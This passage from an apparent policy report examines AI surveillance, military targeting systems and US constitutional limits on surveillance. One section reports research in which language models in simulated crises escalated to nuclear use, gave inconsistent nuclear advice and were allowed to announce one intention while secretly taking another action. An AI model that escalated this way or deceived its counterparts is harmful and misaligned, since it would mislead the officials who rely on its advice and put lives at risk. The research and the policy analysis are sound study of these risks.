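Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) doubt, in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, that AI surveillance tools give a government full control. Recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has expanded. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country and ended in open criticism of the national leadership. Surveillance makes it riskier to organise, but it does not remove grievances such as unpaid wages and seized land, and people may trust a government less when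 they know it is watching them.

Protest might have risen even more without facial recognition, so its rise does not contradict *AI-tocracy*. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent, and Beraja and colleagues do not attribute most of China's political stability to AI.

### Xinjiang and five other systems

The harshest known use of AI surveillance is in Xinjiang, in western China, where police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how the platform combines people's medical, biometric, location and utility records with their communications and with databases of second-hand cars. Officials can add reports of religious behaviour, such as donating to a mosque. Some of the cameras that supply the platform run software meant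 to recognise Uyghurs.

However, investigators found that the platform used simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions to decide whom to detain. Mass detention therefore did not require a frontier model or accurate predictions. A language model might still make such a system worse by reading what people write and picking out critics who had broken none of the rules.

Sania and colleagues compared this platform with five other systems:

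- licence-plate cameras made by Flock Safety, in more than 6,000 American cities
- British police vans with live facial recognition
- software for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- an Israeli military system for identifying targets
- a system that lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces

Surveillance systems have shown similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies. Moscow introduced its facial recognition system as a convenience for passengers, but by 2022 it had led police to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Police also arrested past protesters before public holidays, when no protest had begun. In the United States, people who search Flock's license plate records have to give a reason, but many enter one so vague that an auditor cannot tell whether the search was proper. Informal sharing of the data has also let federal agencies get round state laws.

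The comparison cannot show that these systems are equally dangerous everywhere, because Sania and colleagues picked six cases and looked for features that help authoritarian practices, not ones that might restrain them. Their own evidence shows a clear difference between places, since Amsterdam is the only one where officials are confirmed to have shut a system down, which they did after testing it and auditing it for bias.

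### Immigration enforcement in the United States

ICE belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), where law enforcement was the most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Language models already help with several steps of ICE's work. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's list of AI uses, describes a model that summarises tips from the public so that staff can find urgent ones sooner. FedScoop reports that the models used for this are commercially available and have not been trained on the agency's data.

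ELITE, which Palantir built for ICE, is more controversial. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) summarises reports by the news site 404 Media, which obtained internal documents. ELITE shows possible deportation targets on a map, compiles a file on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. It uses government databases, data brokers and the open internet. According to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, some of the data come from the Department of Health and Human Services. Later reporting and sworn testimony from officers indicate that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where it believes many potential targets live.

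DHS's own account, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes a more modest use of generative AI, extracting addresses from hard-to-read documents such as warrants and criminal records. DHS decided that this use was not "high-impact", a label that would have brought stricter safeguards, and says the output is not supposed to be the main basis for legally significant decisions.

Both accounts could be true if the language model only extracts addresses and other parts of ELITE produce the maps and files. But if the model extracts the wrong address, it could still send officers to the wrong home. The public does not know how often ELITE is wrong or how staff check its results. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that recruits could use ELITE before they had passed background checks, and that the government never published a privacy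 assessment that the law requires.

The concern with ELITE is that an agency can turn records people gave for another purpose, such as health care, into a map for raids. Using ELITE is not in itself state misuse, because ICE's job includes finding people it can legally deport.

### Crime, fraud and the limits of the tools

The same abilities have legitimate uses. A police force that reads tips faster may reach a victim sooner, and better address records could mean fewer raids on the wrong home. False alarms are less of a problem in detecting fraud, because fraud is far more common than terrorism. If 5% of benefit claims were fraudulent, a system with the error rates in the earlier example would be correct on about 98% of the claims it flagged.

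Government tools can perform poorly. In tests, Amsterdam's software was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or who had non-Western nationalities. City officials abandoned it partly because it did worse than the process it was meant to replace. Sania and colleagues note that national police databases in the United States are often out of date or wrong, and that better search software would not correct the errors.

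It is also hard to tell how much repression the tools cause, because governments that already intend to repress people have the most reason to buy them. China had neighbourhood committees, local officials and informers long before it had facial recognition, and it still relies on them. Carrozza and colleagues therefore expect AI to make the most difference in countries that are becoming more authoritarian but have no such network. Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia have shown interest in buying AI surveillance systems. Once a government has connected facial recognition to its national identity database, its successors will find the system hard to remove.

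## Whether state control makes war more likely or more destructive

Critics of state control also worry about what governments would do with frontier AI abroad. They argue that state control would speed up an arms race, that AI makes it politically easier for leaders to use force, and that AI in military command raises the risk of escalation or unlawful killing. Only the first claim is directly about who controls AI. The other two are about its military use, so they count against state control only if a government that controlled AI would use it more often or with less care than one that has to buy it from companies.

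### Arms races and the security dilemma

A state that arms itself for defence can still frighten its rivals, because they cannot be sure of its intentions. If they arm in response, everyone may become less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, an idea that Robert Jervis did much to develop in the 1970s.

The table shows a simple version with invented payoffs. Two states each decide whether to race to build military AI or to hold back. Higher numbers are better, and State A's payoff comes first.

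| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back. But a state that holds back alone gets 0, so it will race if it expects the other to race. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals p + 2. Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. Two states that both want peace can end up racing because neither trusts the other enough.

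A centralised project might reduce that trust. If the United States announced a national programme to build the most powerful AI, China would have reason to expect the United States to race. In the example, if China's estimate of the chance that the United States would hold back fell from 70% to 60%, that would be enough to make racing China's better choice.

If centralising lengthened the US lead, holding back alone would be less dangerous for the United States but more dangerous for its rival, which would then have a stronger reason to race. Suppose holding back alone is worth 1.5 to the leader instead of 0. The leader will then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If holding back alone is worth −2 to the rival, the rival will hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the leader will.

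On the other hand, a single national project would probably be easier to inspect and bind by treaty than several companies. The American and Soviet nuclear programmes belonged to the state, and the two governments agreed to ban most nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

An arms race can also happen without state control. *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (Frazier, 2024) accused the Biden administration of encouraging one while private companies built the AI. In its national security memorandum on AI, since rescinded, the administration told agencies to help American developers stay ahead and to adopt their models quickly. Frazier thought the memorandum gave no serious attention to slowing a race. President Trump's defence secretary promised an "AI-first" military strategy in January 2026.

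The claim about an arms race therefore rests mostly on theory. The United States and China were already competing over AI under private development, and nobody knows how much more China would do in response to an American state project. Supporters of military AI can use the same table to argue for racing, since racing is worth 2 and holding back is worth 0 if a rival is going to race anyway. A well-armed state may also deter an attack, which is why Amodei wants democracies to have strong military AI.

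### The political cost of using force

Leaders who start a war risk their soldiers' lives, public money and their own jobs. If AI reduced the casualties and the expense, voters might be less likely to punish leaders for going to war.

Drones had already made some uses of force easier to sustain. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that by 2017 the United States had been conducting covert raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade. Drone strikes put no pilots at risk, and secrecy made the campaign harder for voters to judge.

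The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a larger test, and it has been politically damaging despite the use of AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. American support for the war has fallen sharply. Even President Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November elections.

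AI may still have made the war look easier than it was. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that his forces had hit most of the targets on their list, yet the war continued. If fast targeting makes leaders overconfident, it could lead to more wars without making any of them easier. But there is no public evidence that AI influenced the decision to attack Iran, and long before AI existed, leaders started wars they expected to win quickly.

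### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public account of an army using AI to select people to kill is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an article about the war in Gaza published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for the article described Lavender, a system that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants. It marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

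One officer said he would spend about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names on Lavender's list in about 206 hours. The army had reportedly found that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. That would mean about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, although the army did not bomb everyone on the list.

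Israel used other systems alongside Lavender. According to The Conversation, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) identified buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when a targeted man returned home, often to his family.

Abraham's sources said that the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant, and as many as 100 in a strike on a commander. People set those limits, and under them even a perfectly accurate Lavender would have led to many civilian deaths, although the army would have applied them less often with a slower system.

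The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Outsiders cannot check either account against the army's records.

Neither Lavender nor the Gospel required a frontier language model, so keeping such models under private control would not have prevented the use of either system. An Israeli military intelligence unit reportedly developed Lavender itself. If so, no outside supplier could have refused the work or withdrawn the product.

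### Maven and the war against Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

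Shabibi describes an early case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

Shabibi also studied strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. He found more civilian harm afterward and no evidence that Maven had made strikes safer. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the military keeps secret which strikes used it and President Trump had loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia earlier that year.

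American forces used Maven on a far larger scale in Iran. O'Connor reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. An attack on the first day hit a girls' primary school in Minab. By O'Connor's count, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ slightly.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials have described parts of it to American reporters. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, explains how the mistake happened. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

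Some staff at the regional command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but Palantir, which supplies Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

Old records can cause such a disaster without AI, and so can human error, as in 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. However, a force that attacks more than 1,000 targets in a day has little time to question each record. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and a commander who lets software set the pace may fail to do so. The public facts suggest negligence at Minab rather than an intent to hit a school.

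AI might also have prevented the attack, because software that compared old target records with recent satellite images could have detected the football pitch. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He thinks checking the results of strikes matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

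Supporters of military AI expect it to make attacks more precise, which would save lives unless the number of attacks rose enough to cancel the benefit. For example, if AI halved the civilian deaths per strike but the military carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

### Language models in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more immediate concern is that language models may influence those humans through the assessments and options the models prepare.

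*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. In each run, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns. Average escalation was higher at the end than at the start in every combination, although most of these increases were not statistically significant. All the models built up their countries' armed forces.

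GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rarely did. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, used them in about 7% of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base had also not been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison overstates the effect of safety training. The result is still a warning to any government that might remove a model's safeguards for military use.

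These models are now very old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in 21 simulated nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. In each crisis, two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had intended.

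At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached different levels.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

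Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident after choosing an extreme action. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game with a deadline. No model made a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

The rules of Payne's game partly explain these results. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough territorial lead won the game, so escalation was often a good strategy. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The models did not always escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

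Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different method. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice.

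Small changes in wording can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked models to advise a country that was already winning against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93%. Five of the nine models recommended a strike in most runs whatever the language, though Touchent had presented the task as a game in which launching guaranteed victory.

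None of these experiments measured what real leaders would do with a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on the same scenarios, so their results cannot show whether the models are more dangerous than existing advisers. But Payne cites an earlier study in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The experiments give good reason not to rely on a model's judgement in a crisis, whether a company or a government controls it.

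### Rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

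The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It also leaves "appropriate" open, so what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. A system like Maven mostly falls outside the rules for autonomous weapons, because a person still authorises the strike. The Minab attack shows that this approval gives little protection when the person relies on bad information.

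The 2023 version was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI published Pentagon contract terms that cited it. But the directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can change without a vote in Congress. A government that controlled both the weapons and the AI developer would be following rules it had written itself.

No treaty specifically governing autonomous weapons is in force. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any country, including one developing autonomous weapons, can block a text.

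Support for action has been much wider in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and a treaty would bind only those that joined it.

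### Military use of private AI

People who favour state control can point out that private ownership does not keep AI out of war, because governments already obtain it for military use through contracts. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018 after protests over its role, but Palantir took over and the programme continued. *Pentagon officials say Grok AI was used to fire 2,000 missiles* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the military also used xAI's Grok to support targeting in Iran.

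This is a strong reply to anyone who expects private control to prevent military use of AI, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that private companies can sometimes limit that use. Google's withdrawal forced the Pentagon to find another supplier and drew public attention to the programme. Anthropic's later refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons led to an open dispute with the Pentagon. A centralised project would leave no independent company that could refuse such uses.

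## How far the US Constitution limits AI surveillance

The main constitutional limit on surveillance in the United States is the Fourth Amendment, which dates from 1791 and forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Courts have used it mostly to control how officials obtain information, and much less to control how they analyse information they already hold, which is where AI makes the most difference.

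### Searches, warrants and third parties

A court first asks whether the government carried out a search, because the Fourth Amendment does not restrict surveillance that isn't one. If there was a search, the court then asks whether it was reasonable.

Officials carry out a search when they physically intrude on private property to get information, but they can also search someone without a physical intrusion. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents recorded a man's calls with a device on the outside of a public telephone booth, and the Supreme Court held that they had searched him. Under the test that grew out of the case, officials carry out a search when they intrude on something a person tries to keep private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

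Police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. To get one, they must convince a judge or magistrate that they have probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence, and the warrant must describe specifically what they may search. They can search without a warrant in an emergency.

The third-party doctrine greatly weakens this protection. Under it, people generally lose constitutional privacy in information they give to a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979, reasoning that customers had chosen to reveal this information and took the risk that the company would pass it on. Companies now also hold people's emails, photographs, and records of their searches and movements, so a broad version of the doctrine would leave most of their digital information unprotected.

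### Carpenter

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police suspected Timothy Carpenter in a string of robberies and obtained records of the phone masts his phone had connected to, using a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The records logged his location about 101 times a day and placed him near the robberies.

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that obtaining seven days of a person's phone location records was a search. People carry their phones into homes, doctors' surgeries and political offices, so the records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers. Police can also use them to trace the past movements of anyone, including people they had no reason to suspect at the time. Phone users hardly choose to share their location, since the phone reports it automatically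 and modern life is difficult without one. The Court called its decision narrow and did not say whether police could obtain less than a week of data without a warrant.

### Chatrie

The Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a particular area at a particular time.

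The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union. Google had the data because more than 500 million people had turned on Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 phones that had been in the circle within half an hour of the robbery. The police chose nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. The police then chose three, and Google named their owners. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a federal court later convicted of the robbery.

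Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. She also rejected the idea that the Fourth Amendment applies only if an intrusion is serious enough. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. A time limit also gives people little protection when officials can choose any two hours from a record of everyone's movements.

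The government's other main argument was that Chatrie had agreed to share his location by turning the service on. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly asked people to turn it on, and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not explain in these prompts how often or how precisely it would track them. She also argued more broadly that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to some service, and that they do not give up their constitutional protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

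Gorsuch would have relied on property instead of expectations of privacy, which he thinks judges cannot measure. Google's agreement called the location data the user's own information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch therefore considered it one of Chatrie's "effects", even though Google stored it, just as a driver still owns a car after giving the keys to a valet. This approach could protect much of the data in the cloud, but might protect less where a company's terms say the company owns it.

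Alito thought the third-party doctrine should have decided the case, because Chatrie had chosen to use an optional service and the police had asked for only two hours of data centred on a public place. He also asked why phone locations should be protected when bank records, which can be just as revealing, are not. The majority did not say how its reasoning applies to Amazon purchases, Google searches or payment apps. Barrett agreed with Alito that existing precedents did not protect Chatrie's data. Thomas joined the dissent only on the point that the Court should not have decided the question.

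The ruling did not settle whether a geofence warrant can ever be valid. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that such a warrant was a "general" warrant, which the Fourth Amendment prohibits because it gives officers too much freedom to search. The Supreme Court returned the question in Chatrie's case to another appeals court. Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled the later stages of the search unlawful, because the police decided whom to investigate further without returning to the magistrate. The Court also left open whether prosecutors could use the evidence even if the warrant was invalid, because the police had relied on it in good faith.

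Google has stored Location History on users' devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Many other companies still collect location data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps collect customers' precise locations.

### Buying data instead of demanding it

Agencies can often get similar information without a warrant by buying it from data brokers. This commercially available information is personal data, such as phone locations, that anyone can buy. Agencies maintain that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to produce records. *End-Running Warrants* quotes agencies as saying that they do not "construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using such data for intelligence purposes.

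The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bars phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to government agencies. But the Brennan Center (2026) points out that the law does not cover data brokers, which barely existed when it was passed. A phone company can therefore sell the data to a broker, which can sell it to the government.

Just Security lists several purchases by the armed forces that journalists or members of Congress have uncovered:

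- US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency received phone location data that included people in the United States.
- Several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by more than 100 billion records a day. In some cases it included people's browsing histories and the contents of their communications.

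The FBI also buys data. On 18 March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked its director, Kash Patel, to promise not to buy Americans' location data. Patel would not, and testified that "we do purchase commercially available information" (FedScoop). His answer did not mention location, but The Washington Times (2026) treated it as confirmation that the FBI buys location data, and as a reversal of what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023. Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases. A week earlier, Wyden (2026) had complained in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights* that the nominee to lead the National Security Agency would not commit to the agency's past policy of not buying such data.

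The best argument for the agencies is that they use no special power when they buy what advertisers and foreign governments can also buy. *Chatrie* weakens their other argument, that phone users consented, because Kagan refused to treat tapping "agree" in an app as giving up a constitutional right. But her wording helps both sides on purchases, because she writes in one place that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location data and in another when they "acquire" it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the decision also leaves open what kind of consent would make location data truly shared, which matters most to companies that want to sell it.

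Courts have not yet decided whether buying location data is constitutionally the same as compelling a company to produce it, according to Criminal Legal News. Until they do, agencies mostly set their own limits. A 2024 policy for intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data, but Just Security objects that the policy does not name location tracking as sensitive and leaves each agency to decide what qualifies.

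Congress could close the gap by statute. In 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with support from both parties. It would have stopped agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up. Two Democratic and two Republican senators included a new version in the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in March. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and was still pending in August.

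The new bill would also renew Section 702, a foreign-intelligence surveillance power that lapsed in June. Supporters hope to renew it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November opposing the use of the defence bill and asking it to end the data purchases, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman who supports renewal, expects "a very different 702" if it has to wait for the new Congress. The purchase ban therefore probably has a better chance in 2027, although President Trump could veto it.

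### Whether analysis can be a search

A ban on buying data would still leave agencies with public posts, their own files and data collected for other reasons. To limit AI analysis of this material, a court would have to decide that analysis can itself be a search.

The main legal argument for this is the mosaic theory, the idea that many small pieces of information can together reveal something private that none reveals alone. Suppose a phone is at a print shop on Thursday, a union hall on Friday and the front of a march on Saturday. An observer would learn little from any one visit, but together they suggest that the owner helped to organise the march.

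The theory has some support in the Supreme Court. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police tracked a car by GPS for four weeks. Five justices thought such long-term tracking invaded the driver's privacy, even though anyone could have seen the car on the road. One of their reasons was that following someone for so long used to be too difficult and expensive to do often. Language models remove a similar practical limit on analysing records, so the same reasoning could apply to this analysis.

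The clearest appeals court ruling of this kind is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore's police used aircraft to film a huge area of the city for about 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots, but the police could follow a dot and use other information to work out who it was. The court held that, under *Carpenter*, the police needed a warrant to do this. However, the police had created the recordings for surveillance, so a court might not treat the analysis of purchased or public data the same way.

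Federal courts have mostly rejected Fourth Amendment challenges to licence-plate cameras, according to a May 2026 review by the Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*. They have generally held that drivers have no privacy in a number plate that anyone can see, and that searching a database of plates is less intrusive than obtaining the phone records in *Carpenter*. Some judges have warned that this could change. One wrote that linking cameras to a larger network or enhancing them with AI might eventually go too far, and asked, "But when?" An appeals court raised a similar concern about combining a pole camera with facial recognition or AI.

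*Chatrie* may lead courts to reconsider some of these cases, since the government can no longer defend phone tracking by saying it was brief. But the decision creates a difficulty for the mosaic theory. Kagan objected to the government's proposed time limit partly because nobody could say when a lawful act would become a search. A court that adopted the mosaic theory would face the same problem in deciding how many records an agency may combine.

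It is also unsettled whether the Constitution protects people's conversations with chatbots. No federal court appeared to have decided the question when the Congressional Research Service wrote about it, before *Chatrie*. Investigators have already obtained at least one warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user by his prompts. The suspect had told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*, and investigators used that question to describe him in the warrant. Kagan compared Location History to emails and documents that people reasonably regard as their own, and chatbot conversations seem to fit that description well.

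If the government owned an AI company, the company itself would probably have to respect constitutional rights, as the Supreme Court held in 1995 for Amtrak, a passenger railway that the government created and controls. But users would be giving their conversations directly to a part of the government. Courts have generally not treated the transfer of lawfully obtained records between agencies as a new search, so police might get those conversations without having to demand them from an outside company.

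### A list of likely protest organisers

Suppose an agency buys phone locations and browsing histories, adds public social media posts, and asks a language model to list the people most likely to organise the next protest against the government.

| Step | Does the agency need a warrant? |
|---|---|
| Buying the location and browsing data | Agencies say no, and courts have not decided |
| Collecting public posts | No |
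| Combining the records of each person | Probably not, unless a court accepts the mosaic theory |
| Asking the model for likely organisers | Probably not |
| Following someone on the list along public roads for a few hours | No |
| Making a company hand over that person's location history | Yes, except in an emergency |

If the agency had instead ordered Google to identify everyone at the last protest, the order would have been a search under *Chatrie*. Kagan listed political rallies among the things that two hours of location data can reveal. A magistrate should refuse a warrant for such an order if the agency has no evidence of a crime, since organising a lawful protest is not a crime. The agency may learn much the same thing without a warrant by buying the data.

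A lawyer for someone on the list would probably challenge the purchase first. If a court held that the purchase was an illegal search, the lawyer could argue that everything the model produced from the data was tainted too. The query is harder to challenge. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the government escapes the Fourth Amendment by inferring facts from records instead of observing them, but the police in that case had obtained the records through a search, and the agency here would say it had not.

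The Fourth Amendment's clearest protection for the people on the list comes only later, if the agency tries to enter their homes, arrest them or make companies hand over private records about them. By then the agency may already have questioned their employers, put them on a watchlist or refused a visa to one of their relatives, none of which requires a warrant.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment protects speech, peaceful assembly and the right to petition the government, so it addresses the purpose of such a list more directly. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights organisation to reveal its members' names, because exposure would discourage people from joining. A model that works out who belongs to a group could do similar harm. However, unlike Alabama, the agency in the example demands nothing from anyone.

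Officials also may not punish people for their political views. Someone who lost a government contract or faced prosecution because of the list could claim retaliation, but would have to prove the motive. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Court held that a person generally cannot sue over a retaliatory arrest if the police had probable cause. An AI system could supply probable cause by searching opponents' records for minor offences. Under an exception in the ruling, an opponent arrested this way could still sue, but only if officers usually ignore the offence and the opponent could show that they had let others go.

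Congress added a more specific rule in the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The rule seems to cover a list of protest organisers. But it exempts records relevant to authorised law enforcement, and an agency would probably claim that exemption by saying it was trying to prevent violence.

### What victims can do about it

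A defendant can ask a judge to exclude evidence that the police obtained through an unconstitutional search. This is the main remedy for Fourth Amendment violations, but it doesn't help people who are never prosecuted. Two of the three people Google named in Chatrie's case apparently had no connection with the robbery. If an agency uses such a list only to watch or intimidate its critics, those critics may never have a trial at which to challenge it.

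Even defendants often fail to get evidence excluded, because the good-faith exception usually lets prosecutors use it if the police reasonably relied on a warrant that later proved invalid. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, expects Chatrie to lose for this reason. Carpenter won in the Supreme Court, but his conviction and 116-year sentence stood.

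Lopez, a law professor and former Justice Department official, also explains why judges may weaken the new protection over time. They usually rule on a search after it has produced evidence against the defendant, and they cannot consider the privacy of everyone else whose data the police examined. Google was sometimes stricter than the judges, objecting to about 3,000 warrants they had already signed. In about 2,500 of those cases, the police did not pursue the matter. In Chatrie's case, the police first asked for further data on all 19 phones and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. A state-owned company might have less reason to object to such requests.

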